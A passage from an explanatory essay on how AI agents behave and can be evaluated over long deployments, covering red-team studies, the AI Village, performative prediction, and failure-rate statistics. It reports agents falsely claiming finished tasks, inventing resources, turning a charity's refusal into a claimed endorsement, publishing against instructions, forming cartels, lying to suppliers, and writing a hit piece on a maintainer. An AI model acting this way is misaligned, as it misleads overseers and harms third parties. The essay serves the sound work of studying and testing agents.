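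Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and were encouraged to break them. Some posed as other people, some used persuasion, and some tried to make the agents waste resources. The report describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and damaged their own systems. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

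In one case, an agent disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several others, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it had not. A test that relied on the agents' own reports would have counted those cases as successes.

Shapira and colleagues also describe attacks that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing and another in which an agent resisted manipulation. They make no claim about how often agents fail. They justify the method by arguing that one concrete counterexample can prove that a weakness exists, and that people are good at finding weaknesses nobody had listed.

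The agents were less independent than you would expect from the set-up. People started most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely planned work for themselves even when they could. So the study is better evidence of how agents respond to people than of how two weeks of running unsupervised affects them.

Twenty attackers found a wide range of failures in a fortnight, which suggests that hostile adaptation depends more on skilled people than on months of exposure. A developer can hire attackers before release. Ordinary adaptation is harder to speed up. The homeware shop's customers aren't trying to break anything, so they will discover the refund request that is always granted only when their own orders go wrong.

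### Agents that mislead each other

Agents also adapt to other agents, sometimes for the worse. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews a project that gave each agent a computer, internet access and a shared group chat. From April to December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. By the end, 11 agents were running at once.

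While the agents were planning the event, OpenAI's o3 claimed there was a list of 93 contacts, but no such list existed. The other agents all agreed and came to believe it, which wasted more than eight hours of work. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place and reported that its software was broken, and other agents then began to doubt their own computers.

Errors like these can last because each agent keeps notes. Several agents record a false claim from the chat, and each can later cite the others as confirmation. This also makes it hard for a person to correct the group. If an agent treats each colleague's agreement as independent evidence that triples the odds of a claim, nine colleagues multiply the odds by 3^9, or 19,683. A human's denial that divides the odds by 100 would still leave them about 197 times as high as they were at the start.

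But if all nine are repeating one agent's mistake, their agreement should count once. The odds then go up by a factor of 3 and down by a factor of 100, so the human's word outweighs theirs. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but an agent that ignores where the other agents got their information will make the same error of counting repeated claims as independent evidence. Correcting one agent won't help for long if the others keep repeating the claim, so somebody has to correct the shared source and every copy in memory.

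Contact between agents can help them. When the Village agents competed to win as many computer games as possible, they told each other which games were going well and copied the best choices. The copiers scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the exercise without shared information, the agents stuck with whichever game they had started. In a few trials, a single agent did about as well as the whole Village, so testing agents together can make a model look better or worse than it is.

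Testing agents separately can miss interactions between them, because agents may not stay separate. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported mass messaging among agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other.

### Whether this evidence is out of date

Most of the live evidence is anecdotal, and many of the anecdotes involve models that few developers would choose today. Tekofsky calls the Village's results existence proofs and notes that it runs only one copy of each model. Gemini's trouble with software might have come from the model or from its early notes about broken software, and a fresh copy might never have had it. Later models were also better. GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of abandoning its goals and inventing resources. Claudius sold tungsten at a loss, but a current model might not.

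Newer models haven't improved steadily in how they treat others. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models. The next month, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned and that Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5 then formed cartels in every game, while Opus 5.5 formed none. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol did. These results come from one company's simulations, with few runs per model, but they give little reason to expect that the next release will behave at least as well as the last.

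The evidence about people also goes out of date more slowly than the models do. Customers share tricks, try again after a refusal and lose interest when the novelty fades, whichever version of Claude is selling to them. A better model changes which tricks succeed. The anecdotes are a reason to include adaptive people in a test, but they are a bad basis for a budget because they don't show how much a well-built agent would lose to its customers in a year.

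### Signs that a counterpart has adapted

A counterpart has probably adapted if the same move now gets a different response. Suppose the homeware shop owner's records show that a supplier used to charge her agent 10% above the list price and now charges 15%. If other shops still pay 10% above list, the supplier has probably learned something about the agent. The owner needs the other shops' prices to rule out a general rise in costs, which would have affected them too.

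New customers are informative for the same reason. If someone who has bought from the shop for months makes a complaint that always gets a refund, they may have found it by trial and error. If first-time customers start making the same complaint, perhaps in similar words, they have probably heard about it from somebody else, and the trick can then spread much faster than before.

She should also add up all the agent's concessions, including refunds and credits, since customers who can't get a discount may ask for those instead. If attempts to get discounts suddenly drop, she should check why. At Anthropic, they fell partly because the staff were bored and partly because they were busy with onions.

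A rival that consistently changes its price a day after the agent does is probably following it, but both might be reacting to the same holiday or delivery problem. The agent can test this by making some small price changes on randomly chosen days and seeing whether the rival still follows.

The same method works on suppliers. The agent could haggle over a random half of its weekly orders, and the owner could compare the quotes that follow. If quotes normally vary by about 4% from week to week, a year would give her roughly 26 weeks with haggling and 26 without, enough to detect a difference of a little over 2%. If a supplier adds half a percent each time the agent doesn't haggle, comparing single weeks would not reveal it. She would see it only by checking whether her prices rose faster over the whole year than what other shops paid.

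## How the world answers a system's own earlier actions

A supplier that raises its quotes is watching the agent and has something to gain, but other consequences of an agent's actions come back to it without anyone planning them. For example, an agent that posts a claim online may find that claim in its own search results a month later. This is still a performative effect, because the deployment has changed the data the agent later encounters.

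In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that past data alone are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy, because people chose how to behave under the old policy and will choose again under the new one. A common illustration is Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold. The guards deter robbers, but because nobody has ever robbed it, the records show no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies, and a naive analyst would conclude that the guards are unnecessary. Economists who accept Lucas's argument try to model what people want and what limits them, then use that to predict how they would respond to a new policy. The same criticism applies to testing an AI agent on records from before it was deployed.

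### A forecast that changes what it predicts

Suppose the homeware shop's agent forecasts next week's candle sales, and the owner puts that many candles in the window. The shop sells 10 a week with an empty window, plus one more for every two candles on display:

sales = 10 + 0.5 × last forecast

The agent sets each new forecast equal to the latest sales. Its first forecast is 10, which is what it sold when the window was empty. Putting 10 candles in the window raises sales to 15, a forecast of 15 raises them to 17.5, and the numbers approach 20. A forecast of 20 would be correct, because it would produce sales of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

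The table shows what happens if the window has a stronger effect.

| Forecast in week | Each candle on display adds 0.5 sales | Adds 0.9 | Adds 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 41.0 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 65.1 | 259.6 |
| Eventually | 20 | 100 | Grows without limit |

A real shop would run out of window space or customers long before the numbers in the last column grew large. But all three columns start at 10, the only number in the data from before the agent arrived, so the agent would get a perfect score in every case if tested on those data.

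Each new forecast takes a week because customers have to walk past the window. If the forecast settles at all, it takes longer to do so when the feedback is stronger. At a feedback strength of 0.5, it comes within 1% of its final value in seven weeks, while at 0.9 it takes 44.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the general theory. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. An ordinary test measures a model's error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues measure its performative risk, which is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

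PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the error on one data point. In practice, developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Each round, they pick the model that would have done best on the data from the previous model's deployment, as the candle agent does.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the world, meaning how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ describes how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, so if ε reaches γ/β, retraining can fail to converge. For the candle forecasts, which use squared error, γ and β are both 2, so this limit is 1, and ε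 is the coefficient in the sales formula.

This theory also covers systems that update more often. An online algorithm adjusts its model as new observations arrive, and its regret is its total error minus that of the best single model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that these algorithms also converge to a stable state if their regret grows more slowly than the number of observations.

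Developers can also retrain more cautiously. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that adds a penalty to slow retraining and prevent large jumps. This helps when a forecast overshoots. Suppose a navigation app warns of traffic, drivers avoid the road, and the delay in minutes is 44 − 1.2 × the forecast. If the app starts at 18 and sets each new forecast to the latest delay, its forecasts swing to 22.4, 17.1, 23.5 and 15.9, further from the correct value of 20 each time. If it moves only halfway towards the latest delay, its forecast goes to 20.2 and then 19.98. With the same caution, the candle forecasts at 1.2 grow more slowly but still without limit.

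### Settling in the wrong place

When retraining converges, it reaches what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it produces. That model may not be the performative optimum, which has the lowest error when each model is measured on the data it would itself produce.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, the chance of heads might be 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5).

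| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.83 (optimal) | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast gives the exact probability of heads. The optimal forecast overstates it but has a smaller error, because overstating it pushes the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts can therefore improve its score by making customers more predictable, without understanding them any better.

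The difference between stable and optimal models matters more when feedback is strong. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for well-behaved loss functions, the two lie close together when the sensitivity is low, so a developer whose system barely affects its surroundings can mostly ignore the problem. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where, for sensitivities between half the convergence limit and the limit itself, retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. The developer might take the stabilizing numbers as a good sign.

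The Stockholm café is a simple real-world case. Petersson says that after GPT-5.5 took over, Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. The agent defended the existing schedule by pointing out that nobody had bought anything earlier or later in the day. But nobody could have, since the café had always been closed then.

Those hours are stable in the theory's sense, since the agent would choose them again from the data they produce. After another month of the same hours, the record of zero evening sales is longer and looks more convincing. Any other hours would be stable for the same reason. For example, a café open only from midnight to four in the morning would have no record of selling coffee at noon.

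Running the café longer with the same hours can't correct this error. Somebody has to open it at a different time, and one evening won't be enough, because at first only passers-by will know it's open. Regular evening customers, if there are any, will take weeks to appear.

### How a charity's refusal turned into an endorsement

The theory assumes that somebody keeps updating the model. But a feedback loop can form even when the model is fixed, because an agent's earlier outputs return to it through its context window. Pan and colleagues described this in a 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In their example, an agent that writes social media posts to attract engagement reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. They argued that tests on static data miss such behaviour because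 it develops over several rounds.

In October 2025 the organisers of the AI Village, the long-running project in which agents share a group chat, asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks which benefits a person may claim, and the Claude models emailed real charities to promote it. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to two agents, and both clearly said no. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes one polite rejection that was probably automated.

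The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful and noted in memory that all future emails should include it. By the end of the campaign, Kozobarich reports, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows the claim through dozens of Opus 4.1's emails until it became "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". AI Digest, which runs the project, found no stated intent to lie or exaggerate.

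The outside world played little part in this, because the agents had invented most of the email addresses and only a few dozen messages reached anyone. The claim grew almost entirely in the agents' own records and in what they told each other, with hardly any replies that might have checked it. A tester could therefore recreate the growth in an afternoon by putting one rejection letter in a simulated inbox and leaving every other email unanswered.

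The campaign still changed the conditions for later agents. The organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Kozobarich notes that rules against contacting strangers made it harder for the agents to find donors in a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. An evaluator who compared the two campaigns without knowing about the rules might conclude that the later agents were less willing to approach people.

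### A public post and six later records

Other people can also keep a feedback loop going, as happened with a long-running model that OpenAI was testing internally. The model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it submitted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as the benchmark's instructions ask participants to do.

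OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already seen it and used its method, a new way of reducing the learning rate towards the end of training. Six successive record submissions, which lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890, cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same benchmark. Opus found the original submission, used its discoveries and credited them.

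That makes Prime Intellect's result harder to interpret, since part of the performance came from another company's model. If OpenAI tested its own model on the speedrun again, the model could look up its own discovery. The idea stayed in circulation after the submission was closed and after OpenAI later paused its use of the model.

The six citations don't prove that the records depended on the post, because someone else might have found the same method. But they let readers trace the records back to it. On most of the internet, people copy an idea without saying where they got it, and an agent that found such a copy would have no way to recognise its own work.

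### A refused contribution and its audience

An agent can also encounter a world that other people's agents have changed. Matplotlib is a widely used Python charting library that volunteers help maintain. After coding agents led to a surge of poor contributions, the maintainers required each change to have a human who could show that they understood it.

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered matplotlib a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) notes that it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", a label matplotlib uses for tasks meant to train newcomers. Shambaugh, the volunteer who refused the code, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that closing the request was routine, but that the agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent later apologised and kept sending code to other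 projects.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. His impression is weak evidence about readers in general. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations he had never written. He guesses that a chatbot invented them because his website blocks AI tools. The site withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

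The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a human either. By then, the accusation was public and other people had repeated it. Shambaugh says he wrote his reply to the agent mainly for future agents that read the page. If they do, they will be reading advice prompted by an earlier agent's actions.

How much the agent did on its own is still uncertain. Its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He apologised, and says he neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. His account is hard to check because he is anonymous, and 404 Media warns that people have overhyped such agents and that some supposed AI activity online was clearly human.

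The operator had also switched the agent between several models, and he could not say which of them had added or changed some lines in its personality file, such as "Don't stand down". A tester who started a fresh copy from the original file might have tested a milder agent.

This case also shows a limit of the theory of performative prediction. The convergence result assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, and publicity doesn't meet that assumption. Maintainers close unwanted contributions every day without anyone else noticing, but this refusal led to a news story, a retraction and thousands of words of argument. A slightly milder reply from the agent might have led to none of it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of such a jump, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate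 between 1 and 0 forever.

### When a simulated response is good enough

To test their theory, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains its model for predicting which borrowers will default. They started from real credit records but had to model how borrowers would react. Each simulated borrower changed things like the number of open credit lines to look less risky, and a constant in the simulation determined how large those changes were. The simulation shows whether retraining converges for a given value of that constant, but finding the actual value requires data on how real borrowers react.

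A simulated loop is good evidence if the world's response to the system's actions is known and stays the same. For example, testers can exactly copy the rules of an inventory system that subtracts each sale, or of an auction with published rules. The theory likewise assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data.

People often break that assumption. Suppose shoppers gradually learn that the window displays whatever candles the shop has most of, and each candle on display eventually adds only 0.2 sales. The forecasts then settle at 12.5 instead of 20. A simulator that fitted the first two months perfectly would get the rest of the year wrong. This is the Lucas critique again, because the 0.5 described how shoppers responded while the window display was still new, not a fixed fact about them.

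Testers could have built part of each of the four cases in advance.

| Case | What testers can build | What needs real responses |
|---|---|---|
| Café hours | Whether the agent treats a closed café's lack of sales as a lack of demand | How many people would come at other times once they knew |
| Charity's rejection | How far the claim grows when nobody answers | What someone who believes it does next |
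| Public post | Whether the agent publishes when two instructions conflict | Who copies the result and what they build on it |
| Refused code | Whether the agent attacks someone who turns it down | Who believes the attack and who repeats it |

It makes sense to test the middle column first. In the speedrun, an agent that never publishes against instructions doesn't start the loop, so nobody needs to predict how the participants would respond. The café's loop, however, continues until the agent tries something new. An agent that never changes anything looks safest there, but it never finds out that it is wrong.

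### Separating the agent's effect from outside events

With perfect data, two weeks would be enough to work out where the candle forecasts will settle. A display of 10 candles raised sales from 10 to 15, so each candle displayed adds 0.5 sales. But suppose power cuts in the second week lead people to buy 3 more candles, bringing sales to 18. The same calculation now gives 0.8 per candle and a final level of 50. The shop would order far too much stock because it mistook the effect of the power cuts for the effect of its own window display.

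A held-out group can separate the effect of the display from the effect of the power cuts. Suppose the shop belongs to a chain of 40, all starting from the same 10 sales. The owner picks 20 at random to put 10 candles in the window and leaves the other windows empty. If the shops with displays sell 18 on average and the others sell 13, the power cuts added 3 sales and the display added 5, so the coefficient is 0.5 after all. Sales will move toward 26 while the power cuts continue and back to 20 when they stop.

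The estimate is still rough. If similar shops normally differ by about 4 sales a week, the margin of error on the display's effect is about 2.5, so the coefficient could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. With an ordinary electricity supply, that would put the final level between 13 and 40. The upper end is so high because small errors in the coefficient change the final level more as the coefficient approaches 1.

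The comparison also assumes that what happens in one group doesn't affect the other. If people see a candle in one shop's window and buy it at a nearby shop in the other group, the display raises sales in both groups and its effect looks smaller than it is. The problem is worse with public posts, because nobody can keep a random half of internet users from reading them.

A single shop can use randomised pauses. Each week the owner flips a coin to decide whether the display follows the forecast or the window stays empty, then compares the two kinds of week. She uses a coin because if she paused the agent whenever sales looked odd, the pauses would tend to fall in weeks when something else was going on. The café could do the reverse and stay open late on randomly chosen evenings, announced in advance.

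A pause reveals only effects that fade while it lasts. An empty window stops attracting people immediately, but a supplier who has learned that the agent rarely haggles won't forget it during a week off. For slower effects, each pause has to last longer than the responder's memory, and the analyst should leave out data from the first few days after every switch. The effects of a public post may never fade. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) instead tries to detect a model's influence in the incoming data, which might help where neither a held-out group nor a pause is practical.

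All these methods depend on what the developer saved at the time. For every action, the log should include the date, the version of the model and its instructions, the result of any coin flip, and whom the action reached. The Village agents sent many emails but had invented most of the addresses, so a count of messages sent would greatly overstate their effect. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that warns of possible inaccuracies, mentions only a handful of bounced emails.

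The agent's reading matters as much as its actions. If the developer keeps a searchable copy of everything the agent has published, a program can check whether a web page repeats the agent's own words before the agent relies on it. The agent's memories also need links to the original evidence. If the Village agents had stored Heifer's email next to their claim of an endorsement, any person or agent who opened it would have seen that it was a refusal.

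## How much real running time a claim needs

With 40 shops, the candle chain could roughly measure an effect that appeared every week. Serious failures are harder to measure. If one shop in a hundred has such a failure each year, a developer who watches 40 shops for a few months will probably see none. That clean record is still evidence, and a short calculation shows how strong it is.

### The rule of three

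Suppose an agent has the same small chance p of a serious failure in every user-year (one person using it for one year), and each user-year is independent of the others. The chance of n user-years without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

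When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 user-years without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure per 100 user-years. At that rate, a million users would have 10,000 failures a year. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 user-years is too little running time to show it.

A record with a failure in it is still useful. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so 300 user-years with one failure would rule out rates above 1.6 per 100 user-years.

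The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. Kapoor and colleagues warn that transcripts of long agent runs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and that an analysis may miss some errors in them. If monitoring catches only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers have faced this problem before with software that people's lives depend on. Two papers in 1993 concluded that testing could not establish the reliability such software needs.

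In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how far a clean record supports a forecast. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

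t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After six clean months, the chance of another six clean months is therefore 50%, and the chance of another eighteen is 25%. Someone with good reasons to expect the system to be reliable would put these chances higher, but their confidence in very high reliability would come almost entirely from those reasons.

They also cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No test would find a particular fault that rare, but if a million people ran the software continuously for a year, that fault would cause about 200 errors.

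In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula behind the rule of three to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that would probably take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

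Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. If the same hundred cars drove for two months without causing a reported injury, that could show that their rate of such injuries was no higher than that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Cars in service have since covered much larger mileages. Waymo's driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 to about 39 million across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. These figures come from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, and are based on Waymo's own reports. At the 2024 pace, 275 million miles would take seven years.

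Developers can also design a system so that nobody has to make such a strong claim. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The homeware shop could never run its agent long enough to show that the agent won't send $50,000 to a fraudster. But if the bank blocks any payment above $500 without the owner's approval, the shop needs a much weaker claim about the agent. The shop still depends on the owner reading what she approves.

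### A million users for three hours

A company with many users can collect user-years quickly. The table shows how long it would take to rule out three failure rates if no failures occurred.

| Rate to rule out | Clean user-years needed | With 1,000 users | With a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 user-years | 300 | 3.6 months | 2.6 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 user-years | 30,000 | 30 years | 11 days |
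| 1 per million user-years | 3 million | 3,000 years | 3 years |

A million people can produce 300 user-years by each using an agent for less than three hours. The short duration doesn't matter if the risk of failure stays constant over time. But if the risk grows the longer an agent is used, the record contains almost no evidence about the period when failures are most likely.

Suppose the cumulative hazard, which is the number of failures to expect from one copy of an agent in its first t days, is

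H(t) = (t / 1000)^k

At k = 1, the risk of failure per day is constant. If k is below 1, the risk falls with age, as it might if new users caused most of the failures. If k is above 1, the risk rises with age, and at k = 3 a failure is a million times more likely on day 1,000 than on day 1. Each row of the next table covers 1,000 agent-days in total.

| How testers divide 1,000 agent-days | Expected failures, k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
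|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies for 1 day | 32 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 100 copies for 10 days | 10 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10 copies for 100 days | 3.2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 copy for 1,000 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 3, a thousand one-day runs together have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure. One copy run for 1,000 days has a 63% chance of failing at least once, because its cumulative hazard is 1 whatever k is.

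A single long run could therefore finish clean 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes a total hazard of 3, or three clean runs of 1,000 days each. Testers could run more copies for less time, but at k = 3 each halving of the run length requires eight times as many copies, so they would need 24 copies for 500 days. An error in k would change that number.

Some hazards begin only when a system reaches a fixed age, so no number of shorter runs will reveal them. Boeing 787 generator controllers had a fault that would shut them down after 248 days of running, and testing a million of them for 247 days each would not have triggered it.

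Testers can shorten the wait when the relevant age is a number of steps, because they can run the steps faster than they would occur in deployment. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with only one input a day could meet the aircraft standard after 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. That works if testers can supply the inputs at that speed and each is an independent trial. Neither condition holds for a customer's thousandth day with an agent, because it depends on the earlier days and the customer has to live through them in real time.

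### Finding out whether age matters

The developer should first identify what causes the risk. If notes build up, permissions go out of date or people gradually stop checking, the developer should expect the risk to rise. If every job starts with an empty record and a new customer, a constant risk is more plausible, at least until customers start sharing what they have learned.

The timing of failures can also show whether the risk changes over time. Suppose a developer runs 200 copies for a year and sees 12 failures. With a constant risk, about six should fall in the first half of the year. With k = 3, only one-eighth should, which is one or two failures. If the first six months produce at most one failure, a constant risk is hard to believe, because it would produce so few only 0.3% of the time. Four failures, all in the second half, would be much weaker evidence, since a constant risk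 would produce that pattern 6% of the time. As in the user studies, the developer should stagger the start dates and keep track of copies that drop out.

If no failures have occurred, the developer can't compare failure rates at different ages. The developer can still measure things that tend to come before a failure, such as how many contradictory notes the agent has stored or how many planted mistakes people catch. If these measures get worse with age, assuming a constant risk would be unwise.

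Butler and Finelli mention another approach for systems whose risk changes over time. Testers would put the system into a random state typical of a given age, feed it random inputs, and repeat this for every age of interest. Butler and Finelli thought this would further increase an already impractical amount of testing. Testers could use this approach on an agent only if they had the inside record.

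### Copies that fail together

The rule of three counts each user-year as separate evidence, but copies of one model have the same weaknesses. A message that persuades one copy to give a refund will probably persuade many others, and copies running in the same month encounter the same events.

Even programs that different teams write separately tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed on the same inputs much more often than if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Copies of one model have far more in common than those 27 programs did.

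Suppose that in any quarter there is a 10% chance that someone invents a fraud that works on every copy. A developer runs 1,000 copies for one quarter and sees no failures, which happens 90% of the time. The record contains 250 agent-years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2 failures per 100 agent-years. The real rate is 40 per 100, because each copy has a 10% chance of failing every quarter. Since the copies would all fail together, running 1,000 of them gives no more evidence about this hazard than running one.

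Usually the connection is weaker. In the replayed jobs described earlier, repeated runs of the same model often turned out very differently. Survey statisticians allow for partial correlation by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated. Suppose 300 people in ten companies use an agent for a year, with 30 users in each company and a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 3.9, so the 300 user-years count as about 77, and the limit after a clean year rises from 1 to 3.9 failures per 100. Adding more companies would help more than adding users at the same ten.

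### How drug regulators divide the time

Drug regulators also have to choose between watching many people briefly and watching fewer people for longer. *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995) covers drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The FDA, the US regulator, published it as part of ICH, an international effort to align the rules for approving medicines.

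ICH says 300 to 600 patients are usually enough for the six-month stage. The aim is to see whether the more common side effects become more or less frequent over time, and to detect delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. If none of 600 patients had a particular side effect, that would rule out rates above 0.5%, the bottom of that range, by the rule of three.

Because some serious harms may appear only after six months, ICH also sets a minimum of 100 patients for a full year. If none of them has a particular side effect, its rate over the year could still be 3%. According to the guideline, the number of patients to follow for a year is largely a judgement, based partly on what is practical.

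Setting a separate number of patients for each duration prevents a company from making up for missing one-year patients with thousands of one-week patients. An AI developer could also set separate numbers, such as 3,000 users observed for a month, 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If no user had a serious failure, the upper limits on the rate of serious failure would be 0.1% over the first month, 0.5% over six months and 3% over the year.

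Even so, a harm can be too slow and too rare for such a plan to detect. Alendronate, a drug that strengthens bone in people with osteoporosis, went on sale in the United States in 1995. About ten years later, doctors began to report unusual fractures of the thigh bone after little or no injury, mostly in patients who had taken alendronate or a similar drug for several years. Following a hundred patients for one year would almost certainly not have revealed these fractures.

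### When there is only one run

A drug developer can give the same pill to hundreds of people, but an agent that manages a business may have only one business. Petersson calls this the "N equals one problem" and points out that Andon Labs can't set up a million radio stations to see how often a model would play an offensive song.

If each deployment of a certain kind has a chance p of going seriously wrong, one clean deployment rules out only values of p above 95%, and one failed deployment rules out only values below 5%. To show that fewer than one in ten would fail, the developer needs 29 clean runs. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000, so 29 runs like it would cost about $29,000. In another single-run experiment, Anthropic's agents built a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions). Kapoor and colleagues put the experiment's cost at about $20,000, so 29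 runs would cost about $580,000.

A single run can still provide repeated evidence about small decisions. One of Andon Labs' radio stations accepted $250 for an advertising slot. Petersson says the stations spend money as soon as they receive it, for instance on new songs. His chart of daily income and spending shows this pattern many times, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the repetitions come from agents that have each built up their own history, and a fresh copy might develop a different habit.

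Copying a deployment and continuing it in simulation doesn't remove this limit. All 25 repeats of the song request started from the same history, so they can't show how many stations would reach a similar moment.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that results in experiments like these can vary more between runs than between agents. They think such experiments are most useful for showing what an agent can do. For a safety claim, this means a single bad run can be enough to justify a fix, but there is little reason to expect a second good run after seeing only one.

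### Evidence that expires

Alendronate was the same molecule in 2005 as in 1995, so ten years of evidence all concerned the same product. AI models change within months. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, and Andon Labs replaced the model running its Stockholm café after a few months. If a developer replaces its model every six months, no user can spend a year with the same one, so a one-year trial of a single model can't be completed.

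However, replacing the model doesn't make the whole deployment new. If the homeware shop's owner stopped reading orders in May, she probably won't start again when a new model arrives in June, and she may not know that it has. The new model would start work under a supervisor already in her sixth month of the deployment. A test that pairs the new model with a new user would miss that combination.

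Some of the evidence from the old model therefore remains useful. How long people take to stop checking probably depends more on how often they see a mistake than on which model made it. A rival that has learned to follow the agent's prices will probably continue until the new agent's behaviour gives it a reason to stop. But how readily the agent gives in to a customer depends heavily on the model, and a new model may act differently even with the same memory file.

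The developer's record with earlier models is another source of confidence, though a weak one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For someone with no prior opinion, the chance that it will succeed again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

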